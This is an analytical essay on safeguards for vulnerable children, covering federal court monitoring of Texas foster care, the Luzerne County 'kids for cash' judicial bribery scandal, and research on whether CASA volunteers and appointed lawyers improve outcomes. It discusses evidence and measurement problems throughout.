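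The appeals court had other reasons to reverse the contempt order. Part of the fine was for investigations that were already late, and nothing Texas did could make them timely. The court concluded that fining Texas for them was punishment, which would require a jury trial, and also violated the state's immunity from such fines.

The court then removed Jack from the case for her "highly antagonistic demeanor" toward state officials. She had asked two commissioners whether they had ever seen the inside of a jail cell, and when a witness had no news of a commissioner who had recently had surgery, she said, "Nobody cares." She had also pressed the children's lawyers to ask for contempt. Legal experts told The Texas Lawbook that the ruling had a solid legal basis, but they were stunned by the court's indifference to the remaining problems. A judge's anger on the children's behalf can hurt their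 case if it gives the state grounds to have her removed.

### Texas asks to leave

In 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to restore Jack to the case, and Judge Randy Crane took over. In June 2026 the court released three monitors' reports, which covered 2023 and 2024. They described a "strong" performance on caseloads but "significant concerns" about foster homes with a history of abuse or neglect. In one home, a foster father had pointed a gun at children to discipline them. Another home closed only after a child died of a fentanyl overdose.

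The monitors also worried that the state let a home stay open if the agency that placed children there disagreed with closing it, according to The Texas Tribune. These private agencies need homes to offer and the state needs the beds, so neither has much reason to close a questionable home. This resembles capture, although nobody has shown that a shortage of beds caused any particular decision.

On October 20, 2026, Crane opened a hearing on Texas's request to end the monitoring. The state admits that it has not fully complied, according to Infobae's *Texas pide poner fin a 15 años de supervisión federal* (2026). It starts 79 percent of the most urgent abuse investigations within the required 24 hours and tells children how to report abuse, as required, in 83 percent of cases.

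Texas argues that substantial compliance is enough. The children's lawyers say the order requires full compliance and then three more years of court jurisdiction. The 2024 ruling helps Texas, but it applied the looser standard to a contempt finding on two orders, not to ending the case. Full compliance seems too strict if it means one late investigation in a thousand keeps a state under supervision. But at 79 percent compliance, about one in five of the most urgent investigations starts late.

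The two sides also disagree about EMPOWER, a private contractor that managed foster care for about 3,000 children in Dallas and seven other counties. The state noticed in 2024 that EMPOWER could not keep its caseworkers and sent experienced ones to help. The staffing problems persisted after these workers returned to their own jobs in late 2025, according to KSAT's *More than $350M in foster care reforms, oversight, enough to end court* (2026). In March 2026, after a second child in EMPOWER's care died, the state moved to take over its operations. The state ended the contract in July.

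Lawyers for Texas say the system worked as it should, since the state took control within two days and checked on nearly every child within six weeks. But the state had known about the staffing problems for well over a year. The children's lawyers argue more convincingly that the improvements may not last, particularly now that private contractors look after 61 percent of foster children.

### Federalism and cost

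The appeals court objects to long supervision mainly because voters choose the officials who run a state agency but not federal judges. Jones wrote that judges may not become "permanent de facto superintendents of major state agencies". State representative James Frank complained in 2023 that Jack was as much the commissioner as the actual commissioner.

This argument has some merit, because legislators can't spend money elsewhere once a judge orders the state to spend it on foster care. But elections are a weak protection for foster children, who cannot vote and whose parents have lost custody of them. Courts are most useful when elected officials have known about a problem for years and done little about it. Several studies and audits had warned since 1996 that Texas had too few caseworkers, and it still had too few when Jack ruled.

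Court supervision is also expensive. By August 2025, Texas had spent $298.6 million on the case, including $78.1 million on the monitors. In October 2026, officials put the monitors' cost at $66 million, which may leave out one agency's share. The monitors cost about $13 million a year, under 1 percent of the $2 billion budget the appeals court mentioned. The largest item was about $115 million for compliance staff. Another $80.5 million went to providers for round-the-clock supervision, which protects children more directly.

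Monitors, like guardians who bill by the hour, earn more the longer a case continues. Their bills fell from $3.4 million to $1.4 million in the quarter after Jack left, and Texas DFPS said the monitors' billing had become more consistent with the legislature's rules. They may have overcharged before, or they may be checking less now. But the monitors reported much of the progress that Texas cites in asking to end their work, so their fees can't have determined everything they wrote.

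The evidence is stronger for the complaint that courts measure compliance on paper. A facility can move to lighter supervision after a year if it has gone six months without a serious citation in the areas of its plan and has no open investigations. This test depends on inspectors finding and recording problems. In 2022, 21 facilities left heightened monitoring, and the monitors reported safety violations within six months of a facility's release. At a Houston provider, someone had reported cockroaches and rats 15 days before its release. The monitors caught these problems because they went beyond the state's own paperwork, which is as much an argument for independent monitors as against paper targets.

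### Why before-and-after figures can mislead

Texas had about 12,000 children in long-term foster care in 2011 and about 6,800 in 2025. In 2021 the legislature made it harder to remove a child for neglect by requiring "immediate danger" in place of "substantial risk", according to The Texas Tribune's *Federal judge to weigh Texas bid to dismiss 15-year-old suit* (2026). Removals fell by almost half. With the same number of caseworkers, the decline in children in long-term care would have cut a caseload of 21 to 12. Texas did hire more caseworkers, but the court was not responsible for the whole drop in caseloads.

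According to the state, children entering care today often have more serious trauma and need more help than before. They might come to harm more often than the children of 2011 did, even if care had improved.

Death counts are also weak evidence of whether foster care became safer. Texas investigated 997 deaths for possible abuse or neglect in fiscal year 2022 and 581 in fiscal year 2025. These figures include children outside state care, and they depend partly on which reports the agency accepts. Deaths in foster care are rare enough that a few more or fewer in a year could be chance.

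Recorded abuse is even harder to interpret. Suppose 100 of 1,000 foster children are abused in a year, and investigators confirm 30 cases. A court then forces the state to investigate properly. The next year 80 children are abused and investigators confirm 60 cases. Recorded abuse has doubled while actual abuse has fallen by a fifth. (Anonymous surveys of the children could help to tell the two apart.)

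Michigan settled a similar lawsuit in 2008 and agreed to federal monitoring. After 18 years and at least $40 million, it was failing 19 of 24 performance measures, according to CBS News' *Michigan has spent $40 million trying to fix foster care*. Its rate of confirmed abuse and neglect rose from 5.6 per 100,000 days in care in 2021 to more than 14, well above the federal benchmark of 9.07.

Abuse in Michigan's foster care probably did increase, though the figures can't prove it. Better detection might explain a rise in the first few years of monitoring, but the state had been under supervision for 13 years by 2021. Investigators would have had to become much more thorough after that, and the monitors found that a third of 150 randomly chosen investigations were still inadequate. An expert hired by the state replied that most foster children in Michigan are safe. This is surely true, since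 there were 447 confirmed incidents among about 9,200 children, but it doesn't explain why the rate more than doubled. Michigan has asked to end its supervision.

Comparing Texas or Michigan with states that weren't sued would help only a little, because lawyers choose states with terrible foster care, and a system at its worst may improve without a lawsuit. The timing in Texas is better evidence, because the state's investigations improved after the court ordered that specific change and the state had begun to cooperate more with the lawsuit.

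If Crane ends the monitoring, Texas may not keep publishing figures this detailed, and it would then be hard to tell whether investigations were still on time.

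## What happened when judges took money from the owners of a detention centre?

Between 2003 and 2006, two judges in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, took about $2.8 million from the builder and a co-owner of two private detention centres. Mark Ciavarella ran the county's juvenile court from 1996 to 2008, and the centres held children from his court. Michael Conahan ran the courthouse as president judge from 2002 to 2006. The press called the scandal "kids for cash".

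A juvenile court judge "adjudicates" children delinquent rather than convicting and sentencing them in the usual sense. The judge may then order a placement, which means that the child has to live in a detention centre, a camp or another facility.

### Closing the county's own centre

The county used to hold children at the River Street Center, a 22-bed facility it owned. Ciavarella called it a dump. It needed repairs, but state inspectors found it safe and renewed its license, according to the Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice (2010), which Pennsylvania set up to investigate the scandal. A county commissioner who opposed the closure put the cost of repairs at $2 million to $4 million.

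The judges brought together Robert Powell, a local lawyer, and Robert Mericle, a builder. Powell and a partner founded PA Child Care, and Mericle built its 48-bed centre. In January 2002 Conahan signed an agreement under which the court would pay the company $1,314,000 a year. That December he cut funding for River Street from the court budget, and the court returned River Street's license to the state. PA Child Care opened in February 2003, and a sister centre in the west of the state followed in 2005.

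The table's list of payments comes from *United States of America v. Mark A. Ciavarella, Jr*, an August 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania.

| Date | Amount | Form of the payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2003 | $997,600 | "Referral fee" from Mericle for the first centre |
| January–September 2004 | $590,000 | "Rent" from Powell for a Florida condominium |
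| July 2005 | $1,000,000 | "Referral fee" for the second centre |
| February 2006 | $150,000 | "Referral fee" for enlarging the first centre |
| August–December 2006 | $143,500 | Boxes of cash from Powell |

Conahan also protected the company from scrutiny. State auditors found that PA Child Care had made a 28 percent profit in its first ten months and asked the county to wait for a full audit before signing a long lease. The county approved a 20-year lease worth $58 million anyway. When the company sued to keep its figures secret, Conahan ruled in its favour, and the state had to suspend the audit. A higher court reversed him 11 months later. In their final report, in January 2008, the auditors concluded that the county was overpaying by about $2 million a year.

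### A minute in court

In 2006 an eighth-grade girl came before Ciavarella on a drug charge and pleaded guilty. He asked where it had happened, and she said at school. He had given a talk there, and he made her repeat his promise to send away students who broke the law. He then sent her to a residential program "until she learns her lesson". The transcript takes about a minute to read aloud and does not mention a lawyer.

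The offences were often minor. A 16-year-old known as A.A., who had never been in trouble, raised her middle finger at a police officer. Probation staff told her she didn't need a lawyer because the case wasn't a big deal. She spent two months at PA Child Care and six at another facility.

Until 2004 Ciavarella also held an occasional "fine court" for children who owed money. He locked up an 11-year-old who did not have $488.50 and said the boy could stay in detention until he paid. The probation department's fiscal officer eventually objected that it made no sense to spend $200 a day on detention to collect $400.

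Children have had a constitutional right to a lawyer in these cases since 1967. They could waive it only if they understood what they were giving up. From October 2005 a state rule required the judge to check this by questioning the child in court. In Luzerne County, probation officers instead had children sign a form before the hearing.

| Year | Proceedings where the child waived a lawyer, Luzerne County | Pennsylvania |
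| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | 54.8% | 7.4% |
| 2003 | 50.2% | 7.9% |
| 2004 | 50.2% | 4.8% |

Ciavarella also ordered placements unusually often. In 2003 he ordered 330, 22 percent of all placements in Pennsylvania, although the county had less than 3 percent of the state's population. In 2007 he placed 25.8 percent of the children he found delinquent, more than double the state average.

Ciavarella knew that children had a right to a lawyer. In 2001 an appeals court had overturned his decision to send away a 13-year-old who didn't have one, and he told the press, "I'll never do it again." The boy's guilty plea had consisted of a nod, according to the Juvenile Law Center's *Luzerne County Timeline* (2013).

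### Why nobody stopped him

The payments were secret, but the hearings took place in front of prosecutors, defence lawyers and probation officers. Jacqueline Musto Carroll, who became district attorney in 2008, told the Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice that people now had the benefit of knowing Ciavarella was a criminal. This is a weak excuse, because the people at the hearings could see that half the children had no lawyer without knowing about the money.

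Carroll and her predecessor, David Lupas, had never set foot in juvenile court as prosecutors. The junior lawyers they sent there learned the job by watching colleagues and assumed the signed forms were good enough. One of them, Samuel Sanguedolce, recalled that parents and teachers used to come to court to thank the judge for saving a child. Families whose children had been harmed did not come back to say so, so the prosecutors heard mostly about successes and the placements seemed to be working.

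Basil Russin, the chief public defender, assigned one lawyer to juvenile court for about four hours a week. In 2007 a new assistant, Jonathan Ursiak, told him that many children had no lawyer and that their waivers were improper. Russin replied that the office was not going to look for clients. He later pointed out that his office was one floor below juvenile court and that no parent had ever come down to ask for help. But a parent who had just signed away a child's right to a lawyer may not have known that they could still ask for one.

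A lawyer couldn't always keep a child out of detention. A 13-year-old called M. had pushed his mother's boyfriend and thrown a piece of steak at him. His lawyer argued that the incident came out of a custody dispute, but Ciavarella sent him to PA Child Care anyway. M.'s father contacted county, state and federal politicians without success and then went to a newspaper. Five days after it published the story, M. was back in court, and Ciavarella released him after 48 days away.

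Probation officers recommended what should happen to each child and might have been a check on the judges, but they worked for the court. Tom Lavan, who arranged placements, testified that his boss, Sandra Brulo, told him to "just fill the beds" when PA Child Care opened. Brulo later pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for altering a child's record.

Officials who objected got into trouble. Judge Chester Muroski, who heard cases of abused and neglected children, complained in 2005 that placements were using up money meant for services to the children's families. Within days Conahan transferred him to criminal court. A state welfare official who questioned the county's placement figures at a meeting in 2007 received a formal reprimand.

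The Judicial Conduct Board, which investigates judges, had the clearest warning. In September 2006 it received an anonymous eight-page letter with 33 accusations, mostly against Conahan. The letter named Powell as one of Conahan's closest friends and listed lawsuits of Powell's that Conahan had heard or passed to Ciavarella. The board's chief counsel didn't tell its members about the letter for over seven months. He recommended a full investigation, but in June 2007 the members postponed the matter and never returned to it. A competent investigator who looked into Powell might have found the payments while Ciavarella was still sending children away.

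Ciavarella was also popular. Schools got rid of difficult pupils, the police saw their arrests lead to punishment, and some parents were glad of the help. The ABA Journal's *Town Without Pity* describes a local culture in which lawyers went along with him. The children he sent away, like the foster children in Texas, could not vote, and voters mostly seem to have liked what he was doing.

### A petition refused, then granted

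The Juvenile Law Center, a public interest law firm in Philadelphia, began investigating in 2007 after an alarmed parent called, according to its *Luzerne "Kids for Cash" Scandal*. Ursiak, the assistant defender whose boss had turned him away, helped it gather evidence. In April 2008 the center asked the Pennsylvania Supreme Court to step in and clear the records of children who had appeared without a lawyer since the 2005 rule took effect.

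The state attorney general and welfare department supported a review. The district attorney opposed the petition, arguing that the law firm should go through the lower courts first. The state courts' administrative office, responding for Ciavarella, said the problem was over because he had left juvenile court in May 2008 and his successor was following the rule. The Supreme Court refused the petition on January 8, 2009, and its order gave no reasons that would help the children already sent away.

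Federal prosecutors charged both judges 18 days later. The Supreme Court withdrew its refusal on February 2 and granted the petition on February 11. It appointed Arthur Grim, a judge from another county, to review the cases. He identified 1,866 cases in which a child had appeared without a lawyer between 2003 and May 2008. From a sample of 100 transcripts, he concluded that none of these children had validly waived the right to a lawyer.

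In October 2009 the court threw out every adjudication Ciavarella had made from January 2003 to May 2008, including those of children who had lawyers or went to other facilities. The Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice expected this to cover about 4,000 cases. The court reasoned that nobody could trust any decision from a judge with such a conflict of interest. This was probably the only fair way to deal with so many tainted cases, but some of the children had committed real crimes, and their victims lost restitution payments or orders that had kept an attacker away.

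### What the courts proved

Both judges first agreed to plead guilty in return for 87 months in prison. The federal judge rejected the deal because the sentence was too short and neither man had properly accepted responsibility. Conahan then pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy and received 17 and a half years. At his trial in February 2011, Ciavarella admitted hiding the income but called the money a legal finder's fee.

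The jury convicted Ciavarella on 12 of 39 counts. It found that the first payment, $997,600, was part of a fraud, and the appeals court later agreed that there was enough evidence to call it a bribe. The jury did not convict him on the other 27 counts, which charged bribery, extortion, wire fraud and money laundering over the payments from 2004 to 2006. He was sentenced to 28 years and ordered to pay about $1.17 million in restitution.

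Four of the 12 convictions have since fallen because prosecutors had brought the charges too late:

- In 2013 the appeals court vacated one count of mail fraud, over a financial disclosure form from April 2004.
- In 2018 a district judge vacated the convictions for racketeering, racketeering conspiracy and money-laundering conspiracy, because Ciavarella's lawyers should have raised the time limit at trial. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2019) upheld this decision, and prosecutors chose not to retry him.

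Ciavarella's eight remaining convictions are three for mail fraud, four for filing false tax returns and one for conspiracy to defraud the United States. He argued that he was so no longer convicted of taking a bribe. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania disagreed in 2020, because this type of mail fraud requires a scheme involving bribes or kickbacks. It left his 28-year sentence in place.

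Powell and Mericle pleaded guilty to lesser charges connected with concealing the judges' crimes. In a 2022 civil case, a federal judge ordered Ciavarella and Conahan to pay more than $200 million to people they had harmed, though they will probably never be able to pay most of it. President Joe Biden commuted Conahan's sentence in December 2024, which shortened his punishment but left his conviction in place.

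### Did Ciavarella sell individual sentences?

The proven bribe was for helping to get the centre built. No court has found a payment for each child, although the phrase "kids for cash" suggests one. Ciavarella's placement rate had been above the state average since 1999, four years before PA Child Care opened, and he kept using many other facilities afterwards. His placements fell from 330 in 2003 to 219 in 2007, although a judge paid per child would have had a reason to increase them. The company's guaranteed rent also did not depend on how many children he sent.

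Some evidence points the other way. Lavan's testimony shows that someone wanted the beds full, though he didn't know whether Brulo was passing on an order. Powell testified that the judges felt entitled to a share of the centre's profits, which gave them an interest in its success. The jury seems to have doubted parts of Powell's story, but the sentencing judge found him reliable enough under a lower standard of proof.

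Ciavarella would probably have sent most of these children away even if nobody had paid him. He believed in harsh punishment, as Rebecca Fierle may have believed in her do-not-resuscitate orders, and nobody with power over him objected. The money could still have changed his decision in some borderline cases, and it gave him a strong reason not to change his mind about the policy. A bank investigator might have caught the bribes years earlier, but looking for suspicious payments would not have exposed a judge who followed the same policy without taking bribes.

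### Lawyers for every child

*Lessons from "Kids for Cash," Part 2* explains that the Juvenile Law Center wanted children to have a right to counsel that they could not waive. The Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice recommended a weaker rule, under which a child could waive that right only after talking to a lawyer, and the court would then appoint a standby lawyer. The Commission also wanted courts to treat every child as too poor to pay, so that a parent's income or reluctance to spend money could not leave the child without a lawyer.

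Public Radio Tulsa (2012) reported that since March 2012 Pennsylvania has allowed children to waive their right to a lawyer only in rare cases. Every child in juvenile court in Luzerne County now gets a lawyer, according to KSL's *Juvenile court changes since kids-for-cash scandal*. Under Lupas, who took over from Ciavarella, the court had ordered 65 placements by October 2009, compared with 219 in all of 2007. The judge, the publicity and legal representation all changed within about a year, so the drop can't be attributed to the lawyers alone.

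A lawyer with too many clients may give each of them little protection. Russin testified that when Lupas was judge, one defender handled 800 to 1,000 juvenile cases a year while working two days a week. The recommended maximum for a full-time lawyer is 200. As late as 2012, the state gave counties no money for defending poor children. Appeals were also slow. A lawyer had told A.A.'s father that her placement would end before an appeal could succeed, so the commission recommended that appeals courts decide such cases within 90 days.

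## Do appointed advocates improve outcomes for children?

Luzerne County now gives every child in juvenile court a lawyer. In abuse and neglect cases, states disagree about who should speak for the child and whether that person should argue for what the child wants. OPPAGA notes that researchers have studied the options for over 30 years. The best studies suggest that trained lawyers get some children out of foster care sooner, though a quick exit doesn't show that the advocate was loyal to the child. The evidence on volunteers is weaker and less encouraging.

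### Three kinds of advocate

In 1976 David Soukup, a judge in Seattle, concluded that he was not hearing enough facts to protect children's long-term welfare, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *National Court–Appointed Special Advocate Program*. He recruited volunteers with time to find out more, and this became the Court Appointed Special Advocate (CASA) program. A CASA often serves as the child's guardian ad litem, but in other cases a professional does.

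| Advocate | Argues for | Answers to | Tells the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional guardian ad litem, often a lawyer | What the advocate thinks best | The court | Findings and a recommendation |
| CASA | What the advocate thinks best | The court, and the local program that trains and supervises volunteers | Findings and a recommendation |
| Client-directed lawyer | What the child wants | The child, under lawyers' professional rules | The child's position, and evidence for it |

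Suppose a girl says she wants to go home and mentions that her mother still drinks. A CASA would normally tell the judge both things and say whether she should go home. A client-directed lawyer would argue for sending her home and usually have to keep the drinking confidential, unless the girl was in serious danger. Some children have both a lawyer and a guardian ad litem, so the judge hears both kinds of argument.

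None of these advocates depends on the child for money. In October 2026, about 70 foster children in two Oregon counties lost their CASAs after the network that distributes state funding ended its agreement with the local program. The network had been worried about late financial audits, according to KLCC's *A CASA shutdown leaves Coos and Curry foster children waiting for advocates* (2026), and planned to have volunteers back within two weeks. California cut $20 million from its CASA programs in 2025 and restored it in the next budget, according to the California CASA Association's *California Governor Newsom to Sign State Budget Restoring Funding* (2026). A program that has to satisfy auditors and legislators may still serve children well, but the children have no say in whether it continues.

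### Why children with a CASA look worse off

Most programs have too few volunteers, so judges tend to save them for the hardest cases. Simply comparing children who have a CASA with those who don't is therefore misleading, and can make the volunteers look harmful even when they help. Suppose a court has 100 easy cases, in which 80 percent of the children go home, and 100 hard ones, in which 30 percent do. Having a CASA raises any child's chance of going home by five percentage points. If the judge appoints CASAs in 80 of the hard cases and 20 of the easy ones, 45 of the 100 children with a CASA go home, compared with 70 of the 100 without one.

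The real differences between children with and without a CASA are also large. Caliber Associates' *Evaluation of CASA Representation* (2004), which the National CASA Association commissioned, compared 432 children who had a CASA with 2,399 who did not. Caseworkers had rated 27 percent of the children with a CASA as severely harmed, compared with 11 percent of the others, and 40 percent as at severe risk, compared with 14 percent.

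Caliber used a national survey of children whose families came to the attention of child welfare agencies in 1999 and 2000, and followed them for 18 months after the investigation. It adjusted the results for differences such as age, earlier abuse and the number of risk factors in the family.

| Outcome after adjustment | With a CASA | Without | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
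| Services the child received | 6.05 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Placed outside the home (closed cases) | 89% | 18% | Yes |
| Number of placements (closed cases, children placed outside the home) | 1.4 | 1.3 | No |
| Returned to parents (closed cases, children placed outside the home) | 63% | 54% | No |
| Returned to parents (open cases, children placed outside the home) | 13% | 50% | Yes |

On 15 of 16 measures of development, well-being and exposure to violence, the two groups did not differ significantly. The exception was that teenagers with a CASA reported slightly less support from adults.

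We can learn little about CASAs from the comparison of 89 percent with 18 percent, because many children in the survey never left home, and courts mostly appoint CASAs for children who have been removed or soon may be. Caliber's adjustments could not correct for this. To show that the groups still differed from the start, Caliber tested whether later outcomes, such as removal, "predicted" which children had a CASA, and they did. Caliber called this strong evidence of selection, because an outcome cannot affect an earlier appointment. But the same pattern would appear if CASAs had caused the outcomes, so the test can't distinguish selection from an effect of CASAs.

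Caliber's figures on how volunteers spend their time are more useful, because they compare only children who had a CASA. Volunteers spent an average of 3.2 hours a month on a case, including about 45 minutes with the child. California's volunteers reported 389,426 hours for 10,844 children in 2025, or about three hours a month per child. Caliber found that volunteers spent 2.7 hours a month on Black children's cases and 4.3 on other children's. It couldn't explain the gap, but it ruled out the explanation that Black children's cases had been open longer. Only 779 of the 3,774 cases in the programs' database had usable records, and even those records had gaps. Caliber calculated its overall average from those 779 cases and its comparison by race from 671 of them.

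### The Texas study

*The Effect of CASA on Child Welfare Permanency Outcomes* (Osborne, Warner-Doe and colleagues, 2019) used a much larger sample of 31,754 children in Texas. All were in foster care, so the two groups were more alike than Caliber's. The main outcome was permanency, which means the child leaves care for a lasting home with her parents, an adoptive family or a guardian.

The researchers used inverse probability weighting to make children with and without a CASA more comparable. They estimated from the state's records how likely each child was to get one. Children with difficult cases usually did, so similar children who did not were rare and were given more weight in the analysis. This method can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but not for those that don't, such as a father seeming evasive in court, which might lead a judge to appoint a CASA.

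Children with a CASA had lower odds of permanency. The percentages in the table come from Kathleen LaValle's reply to the study. LaValle, the president of Dallas CASA, also gave figures for the children her program served.

| Outcome | Texas, with a CASA | Texas, without | Dallas CASA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returned to parents | 29.1% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
| Adopted | 31.1% | 28.4% | 20.4% |
| Guardianship with relatives | 30.5% | 31.8% | 34.0% |
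| No permanent home | 9.3% | 8.2% | 4.6% |

For every 1,000 children, this means 25 fewer went back to their parents and 11 more had no permanent home. Critics have made the effect sound bigger. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that opposes unnecessary removals, wrote that a child with a CASA was "20 percent less likely" to find permanency. But the study reported odds, which NCCPR seems to have read as probabilities. If 92 percent of children without a CASA find a permanent home, 20 percent lower odds means 90 percent of children with a CASA do, while a 20 percent lower probability would mean 74 percent do.

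Texas CASA commissioned and paid for the study, according to NCCPR (2010). CASA organizations therefore commissioned both of the large evaluations that disappointed them, so a sponsor's hostility to CASA is unlikely to explain the results.

### How CASA organizations replied

After the 2004 evaluation, CASA officials stressed the positive findings and said the negative ones were questionable or needed more research, according to Youth Today's *An Evaluation of Volunteers Courts Controversy* (2004). LaValle's reply to the Texas study is more detailed, and some of her points are strong.

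Her best objection is that the researchers counted children whose cases were still open at the end of the study as having no permanent home. CASAs get the hard cases, which take longer, so counting them this way would make CASAs look worse even if every one of those children was adopted a month later. This could plausibly account for a difference of 11 children in 1,000. She also points out that "adopted" includes adoption by relatives, so a child adopted by her grandmother does not count as having gone to family.

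LaValle also argues, less convincingly, that permanency is an unfair measure of CASAs because judges decide where children live. Caliber found that in more than four out of five cases, judges accepted at least three-quarters of the volunteer's recommendations. The judges may already have agreed with the volunteers, but CASA programs can hardly claim both that their reports matter and that those reports have no effect on decisions. When California restored CASA funding, the state's CASA association listed higher permanency rates and less time in care among the benefits of having a CASA.

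The Dallas figures are also weak evidence. They cover only closed cases, which excludes the group LaValle thought the researchers had miscounted. They also have no local comparison group, so the results may reflect better judges in Dallas or more relatives there willing to take a child in.

A trial could avoid these problems by randomly choosing which children get a CASA. Caliber describes a small trial from 1991 of a program that recruited volunteers for mostly Hispanic children. Among cases still open at the end, 6.7 percent of the children with an advocate had a plan for long-term foster care, compared with 28.9 percent of the others. Among closed cases, children with an advocate were more often adopted and less often with their parents or guardians. This is too little evidence to justify a national program, and the open-case figures cover only plans, so they don't show whether those children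 later left foster care.

Caliber suggested running a larger trial where programs have waiting lists. Uphaus reports in *Budget Amendment Would Provide First Funding Increase Since 2008* that CASAs in Virginia served 3,430 children in fiscal year 2025, while about 3,400 other children who had been referred did not get one. A lottery among equally urgent cases would not reduce the number of children served. Judges could not choose between those cases, but they could still put the most dangerous cases first.

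### Do lawyers do better?

In 2001 Palm Beach County, Florida, began providing lawyers for children under three entering care. Zinn and Slowriver (2008), in *Expediting Permanency*, found that children with these lawyers left care for a permanent home at a significantly higher rate. Many more were adopted or went into someone's long-term custody, and the rate of return to parents did not fall significantly.

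The lawyers asked judges to make parents and the agency follow the case plan, which sets out what parents must do to get their child back. They also filed petitions to end parental rights and helped find adoptive homes. A presentation from the Georgia Office of the Child Advocate reports that the effect seemed to appear after a court approved the plan. This suggests that the lawyers made the most difference by shaping the plan's contents.

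Zinn and Slowriver say such programs are meant to give children lawyers who faithfully represent their wishes. But this program's goal was to get children out of care sooner, and its lawyers pursued that goal for clients too young to agree or object. A two-year-old, for example, can't ask a lawyer to end her mother's parental rights. The lawyers may well have been right about what was best. The study is good evidence that a determined lawyer can speed up a case, but not that the lawyer was following the child's instructions.

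Supporters of giving children lawyers sometimes cite a larger figure, such as the claim in a toolkit from The Center for Children (2026) that children with lawyers reached permanency at rates "up to 3.5 times greater" than others. That figure is the largest estimate, and a higher rate can mean that children find permanent homes sooner without many more of them ever finding one.

The study with the strongest design is QIC-ChildRep, a federally funded project that tested a training program from the University of Michigan Law School. Between 2012 and 2015, researchers randomly assigned children's lawyers in Georgia and Washington State to receive the training or not, according to QIC-ChildRep's *Research Design*. The training consisted of two days of instruction in six core skills, followed by quarterly meetings and coaching. Because assignment was random, neither a judge's view of a case nor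 a lawyer's enthusiasm could have determined who was trained.

Trained lawyers contacted the children more often and did more negotiating. QIC-ChildRep's *Research Findings* reports that in Washington, children with trained lawyers were 40 percent more likely to reach permanency within six months of placement. If 20 of 100 children with untrained lawyers reached permanency in that time, 28 of 100 with trained lawyers would. The 40 percent figure is for Washington alone, and the evaluators' own summary, Chapin Hall's *Training for Attorneys Representing Children Affects Some Child Welfare Outcomes*, makes only a modest claim. The experiment compared trained lawyers with untrained ones, so it can't show how children would have done without a lawyer.

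Washington gave lawyers to 434 children in two counties, Grant and Lewis, and compared them with children in two other counties who had none. Partners for Our Children's *Evaluation of the Washington State Children's Representation Program 2025* (2025) summarizes the results. Children with lawyers were 45 percent more likely to return to their parents. They also had 30 percent fewer placements and 65 percent fewer school changes, not counting moves up to the next school.

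The researchers used difference-in-differences. If reunification rose by ten points in the counties with lawyers and by four points in the others, they would credit the lawyers with six points. The method allows for counties that start out different, but it assumes they would have changed by the same amount without the lawyers. With only two counties in each group, one new judge or agency director could make that assumption false.

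In 2021 the state legislature passed a law to provide children with lawyers across the state, based on what Washington Courts called "early preliminary findings". Under the program, children aged eight and over get a lawyer, and younger children get one when the state asks a court to end their parents' rights. By October 2025 the program had reached 20 of 39 counties and served 3,220 young people. The rest of the expansion is on hold, and the last counties, including Seattle's, are due to join by 2032.

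This delay is bad for children in those counties but useful for research, because the counties can serve as a comparison for many years. Partners for Our Children planned to report results by summer 2026. It will have to deal with selection again, since the state started with the counties with the highest need, according to the Washington State Center for Court Research's *About the Children's Representation Program Research*.

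### Does a faster placement show loyalty?

Lawyers led to more adoptions in Palm Beach and to more children going home in Washington. Both outcomes count as success because both count as permanency, although a particular child may want one and fear the other. The federal government's measures for CASA programs had the same problem. According to the Inspector General, they included services provided, cases permanently closed and plans achieved "for reunification or adoption". An advocate could do well on all of these measures by agreeing with whatever the agency proposed.

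Suppose a nine-year-old wants to live with her grandmother, and the agency has found an adoptive couple. Her advocate supports the adoption, and the case closes in ten months. Another advocate would have insisted on an assessment of the grandmother, found her suitable and closed the case in sixteen months. The first advocate would score higher in a study that measured time in care.

In QIC-ChildRep, lawyers reported how far their advocacy in court had agreed with what the child wanted. In Washington, where lawyers are supposed to follow the child's wishes, trained lawyers got children out of care sooner than untrained ones but reported significantly less agreement.

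This may be less bad than it sounds, because the trained lawyers put more effort into contact with the children and so may have noticed disagreements that the others missed. They also rated their own understanding of the child's goals slightly lower, which fits that explanation, though the difference was not statistically significant. But the training may also have made them more confident in their own view of the case, and we can't tell from self-reports which lawyers were disloyal and which were honest.

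A better measure would start with a record of what the child wants, made by someone other than the advocate. An interviewer could ask her in private soon after she enters care, and again before each major hearing because children change their minds. Researchers would then compare her answers with what the advocate asked the judge to do. The Washington pilot took a step in this direction with a tracking sheet that covered the child's desired placement.

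They would also need to look separately at cases where the child and the agency disagree. If 70 of 100 children want what the agency proposes, an advocate who always backs the agency would match the child's wishes in 70 percent of cases and look fairly loyal, despite opposing the child's wishes in all of the other 30.

A guardian ad litem or a CASA is supposed to recommend what is best for the child, so disagreeing with the child isn't disloyal in itself. Researchers could check whether the advocate's report to the judge included the child's wishes and gave reasons specific to that child for recommending something else. They could also check whether an advocate who disagrees with children nearly always sides with the agency that recommends her for appointments, since one-sided errors of this kind suggest capture. A baby can't state any wishes, so independent reviewers could read the file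 and write their own recommendations without knowing who had paid the advocate or what she advised.

Judges' opinions are easier to collect. The National CASA Association commissioned a survey of judges, Organizational Research Services' *Evaluation of Court Appointed Special Advocates/Guardians ad Litem Volunteer Impact* (2005). A judge can tell whether a report is thorough and arrives on time, but often can't tell whether it misrepresents the child. Young people in the studies that Partners for Our Children reviewed cared whether their lawyer kept in touch and made sure they were heard. They would give low ratings to an advocate who never visits, but might not to a friendly one who gives in to the agency at every hearing.

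An advocate's loyalty is tested hardest when it harms the advocate's own interests, as in a recent example from immigration court. The Acacia Center for Justice distributed federal money to more than 100 organizations that represented children who had crossed the border alone. In November 2025 the government stopped paying its invoices. KPBS's *Trump administration lets funding lapse for lawyers representing children in immigration court* (2026) reports that government lawyers said in court this was because Acacia had refused to hand over information about its clients. Acacia said that doing so would violate attorney-client privilege. Lawyers can face discipline for revealing confidences, so the refusal also protected the lawyers. The contract expired in July 2026, and more than 20,000 children may now have to represent themselves. In a study that measured only case outcomes, this would count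 as a failure of their advocates.

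## How does abuse by guardians and in care come to light?

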